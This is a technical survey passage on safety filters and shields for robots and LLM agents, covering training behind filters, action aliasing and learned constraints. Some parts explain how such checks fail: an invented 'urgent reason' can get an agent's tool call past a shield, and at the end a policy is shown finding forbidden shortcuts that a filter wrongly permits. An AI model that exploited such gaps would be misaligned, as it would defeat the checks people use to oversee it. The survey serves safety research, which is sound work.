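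One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and into conditions on the details of each call. Another writes test cases from the manual and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares the translation with the labels, and the two models revise their work until the translation and labels match or the attempts run out. An algorithm then uses the result to compute a game between the agent and its environment, and marks the calls after which compliance may become impossible. It also marks the calls that move the task forward, so the shield can suggest a next step when it blocks a call. For example, if an agent tries to book a flight too early, the shield suggests checking the distance first.

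Once the manual is translated, the shield's rules are exact and the game allows for any reply from the tools. The uncertainty comes from interpreting text, which happens twice. First, the translation may misstate the manual. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models does not prove the translation correct. Both models could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Second, at runtime, another model must turn the user's request and the tools' replies into facts that the shield can check. If that model accepts an invented "urgent reason" as fact, the shield permits the business-class seat.

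Anand and colleagues tested the shield in eight domains and report that it improved compliance more than other guards did. With the shield, small open models complied better than unshielded proprietary ones. The shield still keeps only one translation. Suppose a route is 480 kilometres by air and 550 by rail, and the manual does not state which distance counts. A shield that kept both readings could refuse the flight or ask for clarification, but one that used only the rail distance would permit it without signalling any uncertainty.

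### LawZero's predictor

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in 2025 to develop an AI system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm. Unlike the three agent filters above, such a predictor would account for uncertainty about what a rule means, such as the two readings of "distance" in the travel manual.

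Work since the Bayesian harm bounds supports this plan mainly with theory, such as the guarantee in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which holds only relative to the posterior. The exploding bandit was an experiment, but it predates LawZero and used an exact posterior. Neither result shows how often a trained network wrongly permits or blocks an agent's tool calls, and a designer would need those rates to compare the network with ReGuard or MENTOR.

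## Choosing the replacement action and training a policy behind the filter

A filter can use an estimate of harm to block an action, but the robot still has to do something next. During training, the replacement action also affects the policy, which learns from what the robot does after the block.

### Ways to respond to an unsafe proposal

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 earlier methods by how they intervene. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement substitutes a safe action, which may come from a fallback controller or a person. Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one.

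Suppose the parcel robot is in front of the patch by the lifts. Under its policy, it drives straight across with probability 0.6, goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.1. The filter blocks only the crossing.

| Response | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the crossing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Replace it with a random safe action | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
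| Fall back to waiting | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted actions, so left stays twice as likely as right. But the filter must check every action at every step. With 1,000 maps sampled from the posterior, four actions take 4,000 checks instead of the 1,000 needed for one, and a continuous range of speeds cannot be checked one by one. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the filter can verify only a few actions in time, the policy has too few to explore. Masking therefore suits short lists of actions, such as moves on a grid or calls to software tools.

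One proposed method for continuous controls rescales the whole range. If the robot can steer between −30 and 30 degrees and only −10 to 10 is safe, a proposed angle of 15 degrees becomes 5. An angle of 6 degrees becomes 2, even though it was already safe. The method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it cannot represent a patch that blocks the middle.

Replacement needs less information from the constraint model, only whether the proposed action is safe and one action known to be safe. Random replacement makes the robot try more of its safe actions, but it disrupts a policy that already performs well. A fixed fallback is the only practical option when there is no time to compute the safe set. With a learned constraint, the fallback has to be safe under every candidate constraint in the credible set. The fallback can therefore be to wait in front of the patch,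 but not on it, because people may need to step out of the lifts there.

Projection changes the proposed action as little as possible, as in the quadratic program for barrier functions, and suits continuous controls. Projection requires the boundary of the safe set and a measure of distance between actions. The distance measure may not exist for a list of unrelated actions. Some filters search for a sequence of controls that starts near the proposed action and ends in a set where the robot can stay safe. If the search fails, the filter continues with the plan from its last successful search.

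A patch in the middle of the floor can also make the projected action jump. Suppose headings between −10 and 10 degrees would cross the patch. The filter changes a proposal of 3 degrees to 10 and a proposal of −3 degrees to −10, so a small change in the proposal can send the robot round the other side. Designers often avoid such jumps by using a convex safe set, which has no gap in the middle. In this case a convex set could include only one of the two detours, and the filter would block the other even though it is safe.

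Projection also sends the robot to the edge of what the filter permits. If the filter blocks headings with a risk above 10 percent and the risk varies smoothly with the heading, the corrected heading has a risk of about 10 percent, whereas stopping might have a risk of 1 percent. A policy that keeps proposing unsafe headings therefore makes the robot spend much of its training near a boundary that the filter only approximates.

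Of these responses, only asking a person is meant to gather new information about the rule. It suits a robot that can wait safely and will face the same question again. Suppose the patch is forbidden with probability 0.3, the detour takes 2 extra seconds and an answer takes 60 seconds to arrive. Each later trip saves 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 seconds on average, so the robot recovers the waiting time after 43 trips. A quadrotor about to hit a wall cannot wait for an answer and needs a fallback instead.

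Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked masking, replacement and projection on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and a penalty for triggering the filter improved training further. Both tasks had a known constraint and rewarded the policy for stabilising the system, so the ranking may not hold when the best route runs along the boundary of an uncertain constraint.

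### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

Many learning algorithms for continuous control train a critic network to estimate future reward and an actor network, the policy, to propose actions that raise this estimate. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the actor.

In the first case, the learner faces a filtered Markov decision process. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s, this process has

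P̃(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r̃(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The learning algorithm needs no change, because the filter's corrections can be treated as part of the environment. This requires the filter's decision to depend only on the current state and the proposed action. If the posterior over constraints changes during training, the same action proposed in the same state can start to have a different result, so the designer has to freeze the posterior or include it in the state.

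In the second case, the policy's output is the executed action. Training updates the actor using the derivative of that action with respect to the proposed action, so the filter must have a computable derivative, as a projection usually does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best achievable return, the total reward over time, is the same in both cases. The next section covers a separate theorem on whether any safe policy could do better without the filter.

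For some algorithms, even the individual updates are identical when the policy samples its proposals at random and the critic values only states. The critic then takes no action as input, and both routes adjust the probability of the proposal in the same way. The routes differ for deterministic policies, whose critics usually value state-action pairs.

### Which action to store

After each step, the learner stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. If the filter intervened, the designer must decide whether to store the proposed action or the executed one. The choice depends on the algorithm, because an on-policy algorithm learns only from actions its current policy chose, while an off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions chosen in other ways.

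An on-policy learner must store the action its policy proposed, not the one the filter executed (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). Suppose the policy proposes crossing the patch with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.2. The filter makes the robot wait either way, and the reward is −1. A basic policy-gradient algorithm gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. It changes the score for crossing in proportion to the reward times 0.2 if the stored action is crossing, or the reward times −0.8 if it is waiting. Storing the executed action would therefore raise the score for crossing every time.

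If the learner stores proposals, the average change in the score for crossing is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, which is correct because both proposals had the same result. If it stores executed actions, every record shows waiting and the average change is +0.8. The policy becomes more likely to propose the forbidden crossing because waiting earned a negative reward. Most algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average reward, which removes this effect if the estimate is exact. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, the score for crossing still rises by 0.08 per step.

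An off-policy learner can store the executed action, which gives its critic accurate data on that action's effects. But the critic then has no data on unsafe proposals and has to extrapolate their value. If it overestimates that value, the actor keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps blocking them.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a step in which the filter rejects the proposed action. The table shows each one for an example in which the policy proposes 3 m/s and the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. The reward is 1, and the penalty for the correction is 0.2.

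| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 3 | 1.0 |
| Proposal with penalty | 3 | 0.8 |
| Executed action | 1 | 1.0 |
| Both | 3, and separately 1 | 0.8, and separately 1.0 |

Storing both the proposed action and its replacement gives an off-policy critic data on each side of the limit. However, only the proposed action's record must include the penalty. If the replacement speed of 1 m/s were stored with the penalized reward of 0.8, the critic would learn to undervalue a permitted speed.

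### Action aliasing

Even when the right action is stored, the filter can remove information the learner needs, a problem called action aliasing. Suppose the speed limit is 1 m/s. The filter replaces proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 m/s with 1 m/s, so they all earn the same reward, and nothing in that reward pushes the learner toward proposing lower speeds.

It can also prevent the policy from finding a better permitted action. Suppose the best speed is 0.8 m/s, and the policy proposes speeds around 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. It then proposes a speed below the limit about once in 2,300 steps. Nearly all the other steps look identical to the learner, so it almost never gets evidence that slowing down would help.

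With several controls, aliasing affects only some directions. When a barrier filter slows a robot's approach to a wall, the learner can still improve its choice of speed along the wall. In a corner where two limits apply, the learner may get no useful information about either direction.

When the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives every proposed speed above the limit the same value, so the actor gets no gradient there. An imperfect critic may still provide a gradient in a useful direction by accident. When the filter is part of the policy, the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposed speed is zero above the limit, so the actor gets no gradient whatever the critic's estimates are. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage when the filter is part of the policy.

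The usual fix is a penalty for corrections. The table gives the penalty's effect on the reward at a speed limit of 1 m/s.

| Proposed speed | No penalty | 0.1 per correction | 0.1 per unit | 0.1 per squared unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

A fixed penalty per correction is the same for all three proposals. A penalty of 0.1 per unit of correction gives them −0.05, −0.10 and −0.20, so the learner has a reason to propose smaller actions. A squared penalty changes steeply far from the limit but hardly at all near it, since lowering a proposal from 1.1 to the limit of 1.0 reduces the penalty by only 0.001.

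A reward penalty cannot fix the zero derivative when the filter is part of the policy. One remedy is to add the squared correction directly to the actor's training loss, which bypasses the filter. This pulls proposals back to the limit but no further, because the added loss is zero there. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections from a given proposal. If driving at the limit now is likely to require corrections later, this penalty critic can move the policy further inside the safe set.

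### Comparing the two training routes

The tests of these methods used projection filters on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot round obstacles, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better. For each fix, it shows the result with the best of four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

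| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| The same, with reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| The same, with added actor loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| The same, with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a fix did worse on three tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. Adding a fix let it match or beat the penalised environment version on every task in the researchers' statistical tests. The best weight was chosen after seeing the results, so all the fixes look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

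The penalty critic did best on tasks such as balancing, where staying safe also helps performance. The simpler actor loss was better for navigation, where the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles and moving further inside the safe set gains little.

A badly chosen penalty can do more harm than aliasing. On the pendulum, the policy trained with the filter in the environment already triggered almost no corrections in testing, and adding a penalty with a weight of 2 reduced its return from −11.5 to −45.5. For A2C, an on-policy algorithm, a weight of 0.5 raised the return on the same task from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. On the navigation task, every weight lowered A2C's return, and a weight of 2 raised corrections per run from 57 to 100.

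Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, because the program had to differentiate through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues recommend starting with the filter in the environment and no penalty, particularly where a good penalty weight is hard to find. Putting the filter in the policy is worth trying when better performance justifies the extra computation.

### Training a drone behind a filter

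Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined three changes to ordinary training. The filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty on the squared correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They used PPO, another on-policy algorithm, to train a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would break the constraint.

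The highest possible return was 250. The table gives the average return after training, with and without the filter, and the share of training steps that violated the constraint.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
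| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The clearest benefit was the near absence of violations during training. A few remained because the filter could relax the constraints when it found no other solution. The gain in final return was much smaller. The policy trained with the filter reached 214.1, compared with 210.3 for a policy trained with a well-chosen violation penalty, and the standard deviations were about 14.

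Training behind the filter also reduced chattering, in which the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it. With a correction weight of 1, the controls changed less than half as fast as they did after training without the filter or the penalty. Each training step took about five times as long, but the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200.

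On a real quadrotor with a simpler flight path, the return rose from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. A policy trained with only a violation penalty reached 311.7. The policies were trained in simulation, so the real flights test the finished policies, not whether training on the quadrotor is safe.

### When no action is safe

Projections and barrier programs have no solution when every available action breaks the constraint. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that looks for the least harmful action in that case.

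The method needs a harm function, which gives each state a number that is positive when the constraint is broken and grows with the severity of the violation. A critic Q(s, a) learns the highest harm that will occur after action a if the robot then does its best to avoid harm. The filter is a neural network trained to make

‖a − a₀‖² + λ max{0, Q(s, a) + δ}

small, where a₀ is the proposal, δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight on safety. If the proposal is safe enough, the second term is zero and the ideal filter leaves it unchanged. If no action is safe enough, the second term is positive everywhere, and a large λ favours the action with the lowest predicted harm. For a control between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, the predicted harm of the best solution exceeds the minimum by at most 2² / 100 = 0.04.

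Zhang and colleagues train the policy in the filtered process using only the task reward. They leave out the correction penalty so that safety and performance do not compete in the policy's updates. Aliasing can still occur, but it did not prevent good results in their tests.

A simulated humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. While walking, it stayed out in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs and earned 97 percent of the return of an unfiltered policy. A simplified barrier filter could match that safety rate, but only with a lower return.

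In a second test, a push at the start made it harder for the robot to stay out of the protected area. Runs were safe 85.5 percent of the time with FAITH, 84.5 percent with the best barrier setting and 21.5 percent with no filter. The one-point gap between the two filters is small enough to be chance. FAITH's average return was lower, at 80 versus 115.5 for that barrier setting, because the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area.

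These comparisons don't separate the effect of a better filter from the effect of training behind it, because the barrier corrected a policy trained without any filter. An ablation in a driving task isolates the effect of training. Without filtered training, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 percent. A new policy trained behind an already finished filter earned 18.5 and stayed safe in every run, so most of the benefit did not depend on training the policy and filter together.

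FAITH does not protect the early trials, because its filter has to learn from unsafe states too. It has no formal guarantee, and the demonstrations on a real humanoid produced no safety statistics. All the tests used a given harm function. For an unwritten rule, the designer would first have to decide how bad each possible violation is, because demonstrations of careful behaviour do not show this.

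### Removing the filter after training

A policy can come to rely on its filter. If the filter has always reduced a proposed speed of 3 m/s to 1 m/s, the robot will drive at 3 m/s when the filter is off. For example, the return of the quadrotor trained with a correction weight of 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without the filter. With a weight of 10, the return stayed at 210.7, but removing the filter still led to violations. A high return without the filter therefore does not show that the policy has learned the constraint.

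In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn to do without its shield. They used six small grid tasks in which the agent could not fully observe its surroundings. They kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or gradually reduced the probability of applying it to zero. The table gives the average number of violations across the tasks.

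| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Fading the shield works because the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and receives a negative reward, while the shield still prevents most such actions. An overcautious shield can therefore be useful as a temporary aid. In one obstacle task, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it, which gave the agent early experience of success.

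Fading out the filter would instead teach the parcel robot's policy to cross the patch, because crossing saves two seconds and triggers no negative reward. The designer could keep penalizing every crossing that the original filter would have refused, even when the faded filter lets it through. With a reward of −1 per second, that penalty would have to exceed 2. Each unblocked crossing might still break the real rule, so this training should be done in a simulator.

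### Adding a filter only after training

The opposite problem arises when a policy was trained without the filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. A correction from the filter can move the robot to a position that no demonstration covers, where the model may be unable to continue the task.

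A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Every policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task, and the first 50 were ordinary. The other 150 were either more ordinary demonstrations, demonstrations of varied routes with no obstacle, or demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle. The table gives the number of completed tasks out of 20 for two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

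| Model and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied routes, filter | Avoidance routes, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 6 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| π0.5, drawer | 9 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 14 | 8 | 14 | 18 |

Without the filter, the arm collided in every run, including the runs where it completed the task. The filter prevented all collisions, but it left π0.5 almost unable to finish either task. GR00T N1.5 did worse only on the drawer task. With 20 runs per entry, small differences between the two kinds of additional demonstration mean little, but the improvement over ordinary demonstrations is large for π0.5.

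The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. On the sponge task, success rose as the demonstrations covered more ways around the obstacle, even though their number stayed the same. Learning to avoid obstacles in one task also helped in another. When π0.5 trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 13 of 20 runs, compared with 1 after only ordinary training.

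Training on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. Without the filter, the arm in the sponge task avoided collisions in 80 percent of runs after training on varied routes and 65 percent after training on avoidance routes. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent.

The same recordings could mislead a system that also has to learn the constraint, because it would treat a detour requested for variety as evidence of a rule. A designer who uses both methods should label the requested detours and exclude them when learning the constraint.

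## How the filter's errors shape what the policy learns

Researchers disagree about whether filtering limits what a policy can learn. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may become too cautious because it never experiences parts of the state space. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, shielded agents in a small grid world earned high rewards early in training with few violations, while an unshielded agent kept slipping into lava throughout. The effect on learning largely depends on whether the filter blocks actions that the best safe policy would take.

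### When filtering costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the policy's long-run performance. Such a filter executes only actions that keep the system in the largest safe set, and it passes every such action unchanged. The policy learns in the filtered Markov decision process from the previous section.

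The proof compares the best return achievable with the filter to the best return of any safe policy. The filter leaves a policy unchanged if it takes only safe actions, so such a policy earns the same return with or without the filter. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return. It can't be higher, because the filter executes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes. A learner within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return.

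The theorem assumes that training starts inside the largest safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter never change. It also defines safety as a failure probability of exactly zero, which may be impossible to achieve in a busy lobby.

The theorem also does not limit training time, so action aliasing can still slow training down. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) report a case where a shield that preserves the best policy in theory did worse in practice than a simpler shield that only passes or replaces actions. The first shield uses risk budgets, like the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In a grid world with known dynamics, a learner earned 19.0 behind the shield with budgets and 26.3 behind the simpler one. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the larger set of choices that the budgets create.

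Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing the wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car would reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety.

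Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods: an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at the first violation, and a method that limits expected cost. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also led to faster learning and the highest return, perhaps because it kept the car from wasting time driving into the wall.

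An imperfect filter can therefore be permissive enough. But the constraints in these tests were given rather than learned, so the filters' errors came only from approximating the safe set.

### A safe set that is too small

A filter with a learned constraint may use a safe set smaller than the true one. If the filter is otherwise perfect, the same proof applies to the smaller set, and training converges to the best behaviour inside it. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, their learner converges to the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

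Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 10 per delivery by a short route and 7 by a detour. The short route is forbidden with probability 0.06, and the filter blocks any route where this probability is above 0.05. If the short route is actually allowed, the robot loses 3 per delivery, or 300 after 100 deliveries and 30,000 after 10,000. More training does not recover this loss, because the policy already takes the best route the filter permits.

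The block can still be sensible given the available evidence. If a violation carries a penalty of 60, the short route has an expected penalty of 0.06 × 60 = 3.6, which is more than the 3 it gains.

Now suppose an expert would take the short route with probability 0.6 if it were allowed and 0.1 if it were forbidden, since experts sometimes ignore a rule. One recorded crossing is then six times likelier if the route is allowed. It lowers the probability that the route is forbidden to

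0.06 × 0.1 / (0.06 × 0.1 + 0.94 × 0.6) ≈ 0.011.

A single recording lowers the expected cost of a crossing to about 0.63, and the filter reopens the route. Training behind the filter could not have reopened it, however long it continued.

A filter can also be too cautious because of how it calculates risk. Recovery RL, an earlier method, estimates an action's risk by assuming the agent will then continue with its usual mixture of proposed actions and corrections. Goodall and Belardinelli instead assume the agent will switch to a backup policy trained only for safety. Suppose the risk of entering a corridor is 8 percent if the robot then drives as usual, but 1 percent if it then drives as safely as possible. A filter with a 5 percent limit would let the robot enter only under the second calculation.

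### Why trying the route may not settle the question

While the filter blocks the short route, the robot takes the detour on every delivery, whether or not that route is really forbidden. These deliveries therefore provide no evidence about whether it is forbidden, so the probability stays at 0.06.

The designer could let the robot try the short route anyway, but this would give evidence about the rule only if somebody would notice and report a violation.

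If people report half of all violations, one crossing without a complaint lowers the probability that the route is forbidden from 0.06 to 0.03, which is enough to reopen the route. If they report one violation in 100, the robot must cross 20 times without a complaint to bring the probability below 0.05. If they report none, the probability stays at 0.06 however often the robot crosses. In each case, the robot accepts a 6 percent chance of breaking the rule to get the evidence.

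A wrong assumption about reporting makes the filter overconfident. Suppose nobody is watching, but the filter assumes that people report half of all violations. After ten silent crossings, its estimated probability that the route is forbidden is about 0.00006, although it has received no evidence.

### Filtered runs are not demonstrations

Adding the robot's own runs to the demonstrations can turn a weak suspicion into apparent certainty, even though the filter checked every action. In the example, an expert takes the detour with probability 0.9 if the short route is forbidden and 0.4 if it is allowed, so each recorded detour multiplies the odds of "forbidden" by 2.25. If the learner treats the filtered runs as an expert's, five runs that take the detour raise the probability that the short route is forbidden from 0.06 to 0.79, and ten raise it to 0.995.

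False permits can reinforce themselves in the same way. Suppose the route is forbidden, but the filter estimates a 0.04 probability that it is and lets the robot cross. If the learner treats that crossing as an expert demonstration, the probability falls to 0.007, and a second crossing lowers it to 0.001. Under the stricter models, which assume experts never take forbidden routes, a single crossing would reduce it to zero.

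The designer can avoid both errors by recording what chose each action. A detour forced by the filter has the same probability under both hypotheses, so it should leave the posterior unchanged. The same is true of detours the filter forces on human drivers. The policy's original proposals don't help either, because the policy proposes whatever earns the most reward, regardless of the rule.

### Relaxing caution as the dynamics become known

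Some filters are restrictive at first and permit more actions as data accumulate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a list of safe states and a list of possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities. The agent counts transitions as it explores, and every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

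Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield by default, as do Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Suppose an action has a 10 to 30 percent chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield uses 30 percent and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10 percent and permits it. Once the robust shield blocks the action, the agent gets no more data about it, so the range stays wide and the action stays blocked. Brorholt and colleagues found that the shield could keep the agent out of large parts of the environment even if they were perfectly safe.

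Their remedy is to have the agent pick a random action with probability 5 percent at each step, even if the shield would block it. In two of the five test environments, agents that explored only permitted actions missed better routes. However, some of the exploration that corrects the filter is then unfiltered, which may be unacceptable if a single violation is serious.

Even with this exploration, caution still reduced the agent's reward. In one environment, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Averaged over 100 runs, the adaptive method ended with a reward of 8.3 and about 4 percent unsafe episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.9 and had 4.5 percent unsafe episodes.

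A more cautious shield did not always produce a safer policy. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The intervals along that route became narrow, so the robust shield rated it as safer than the less explored alternatives and forced the agent to stay on it. Optimistic shields left the agent freer to look for a better route.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) presents a method that computes a tentative new shield from the data and replaces the current shield only if the new one passes a certification test.

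*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots with continuous states and controls. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, avoids the given failure states and, like UNISafe, also treats a transition as unsafe when several prediction networks disagree too much about it. A filter learns to avoid both inside the model these networks form, and a control policy then learns with the filter applied to its actions. The new data reduce the networks' disagreement across more of the environment, so the next filter can permit more actions.

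The filter places a straight boundary in the space of possible controls and permits only those on one side. With a single control between −1 and 1, one number determines which side is blocked and how much of the range that covers. For example, a value of 0.25 blocks a quarter of the range. Training rewards the filter for keeping the system in safe, familiar states and penalizes it more as the blocked share grows. When Eisele and colleagues removed the penalty in a test, the filter still prevented failures, but the control policy performed worse.

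Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that had to balance a pole while reaching a distant goal, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables and six controls. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs and got a higher return than the other safe learning methods. The initial data did not extend to the goal, so the familiar region had to grow considerably before the cart could reach it. On the walking robot, its return matched that of an established safe learning method but then stopped improving, which suggests that the familiar region expands too slowly when there are many state variables. An unfiltered version got a higher return on both tasks.

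All three methods use a fixed definition of failure, and their filters relax because the agent learns what its actions do. They would not reopen the parcel robot's short route, where the dynamics may already be well known and the only uncertainty is about the rule.

### Getting evidence about the rule

SafeOpt is an earlier method for optimising an unknown function without trying unsafe values. It starts from known safe points and uses a Gaussian process to decide which untried points to accept. According to Oh and colleagues, it uses confidence bounds to assess whether those points are safe.

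Suppose the robot must find the fastest speed at which its load tilts by less than 10 degrees on a ramp. After a trial at 0.5 m/s, the upper confidence bound on the tilt is 8 degrees at 0.7 m/s and 13 degrees at 1 m/s, so the robot may try 0.7 m/s but not 1 m/s. If that trial lowers the bound at 1 m/s to 9 degrees, it may try 1 m/s next. These trials resolve doubt about which speeds are forbidden because each one measures safety, whereas the robot gets no such measurement for a disputed patch of floor.

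A robot can also ask for demonstrations where they would be most informative. GP-ACL, the method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, first finds the points where existing demonstrations touch the constraint that kept the demonstrator from taking a shorter path. It fits a Gaussian process to these points and draws several plausible boundaries from the posterior. On each boundary, it finds the point where the posterior is most uncertain. It picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that an efficient path between them is likely to touch the true boundary nearby. The demonstrator connects the start and goal, and GP-ACL updates the posterior.

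For the parcel robot, this could mean asking a driver to go from one side of the disputed patch to the other. If the driver crosses the patch, the posterior changes at once.

In simulations of a wheeled robot with three different obstacles, GP-ACL correctly classified 99.96, 100 and 99.56 percent of 2,500 test points as safe or unsafe. Demonstrations with random starts and goals gave 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 percent. For a simulated quadrotor, GP-ACL reached 99.19 percent and random requests reached 94.23 percent. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles, where a filter's decisions are hardest. The researchers also used GP-ACL with a real robot arm.

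The method assumes that the demonstrator follows a locally optimal path for a known cost function. In the simulations, an optimisation program supplied paths that met this assumption. With human drivers, a requested detour could still reflect habit rather than a rule.

Asking a person about a proposed action is more direct. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari video games for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it happened. A neural network called the Blocker then learned from these decisions, with each proposed action labeled as blocked or not blocked, and took over from the person. The labels provide information about forbidden actions without the agent having to take them.

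Asking a human is worthwhile when the same question comes up often, as in the previous section's example, but many different situations require many labels. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

| Method | New evidence | Less doubt about dynamics | Less doubt about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shielding | the agent's own transitions | yes | no |
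| Dyna-SAuR | the agent's own transitions | yes | no |
| SafeOpt | a measurement of safety at each trial | not its aim | only if a sensor measures safety |
| GP-ACL | requested demonstrations | no, assumes known dynamics | yes |
| Human blocking | a person's label for each proposed action | not its aim | yes, if the person knows the rule |

### How a policy finds false permits

A policy can gain reward from forbidden actions that the filter wrongly permits, but it gains nothing from proposing actions that the filter wrongly blocks. Suppose a policy that plans deliveries has 100 forbidden shortcuts available, each more rewarding than the best safe route. If the filter independently lets each one through with probability 1 percent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A policy that explores enough will find it and may then break the rule on every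 delivery, even though the filter blocks 99 percent of forbidden shortcuts on average.

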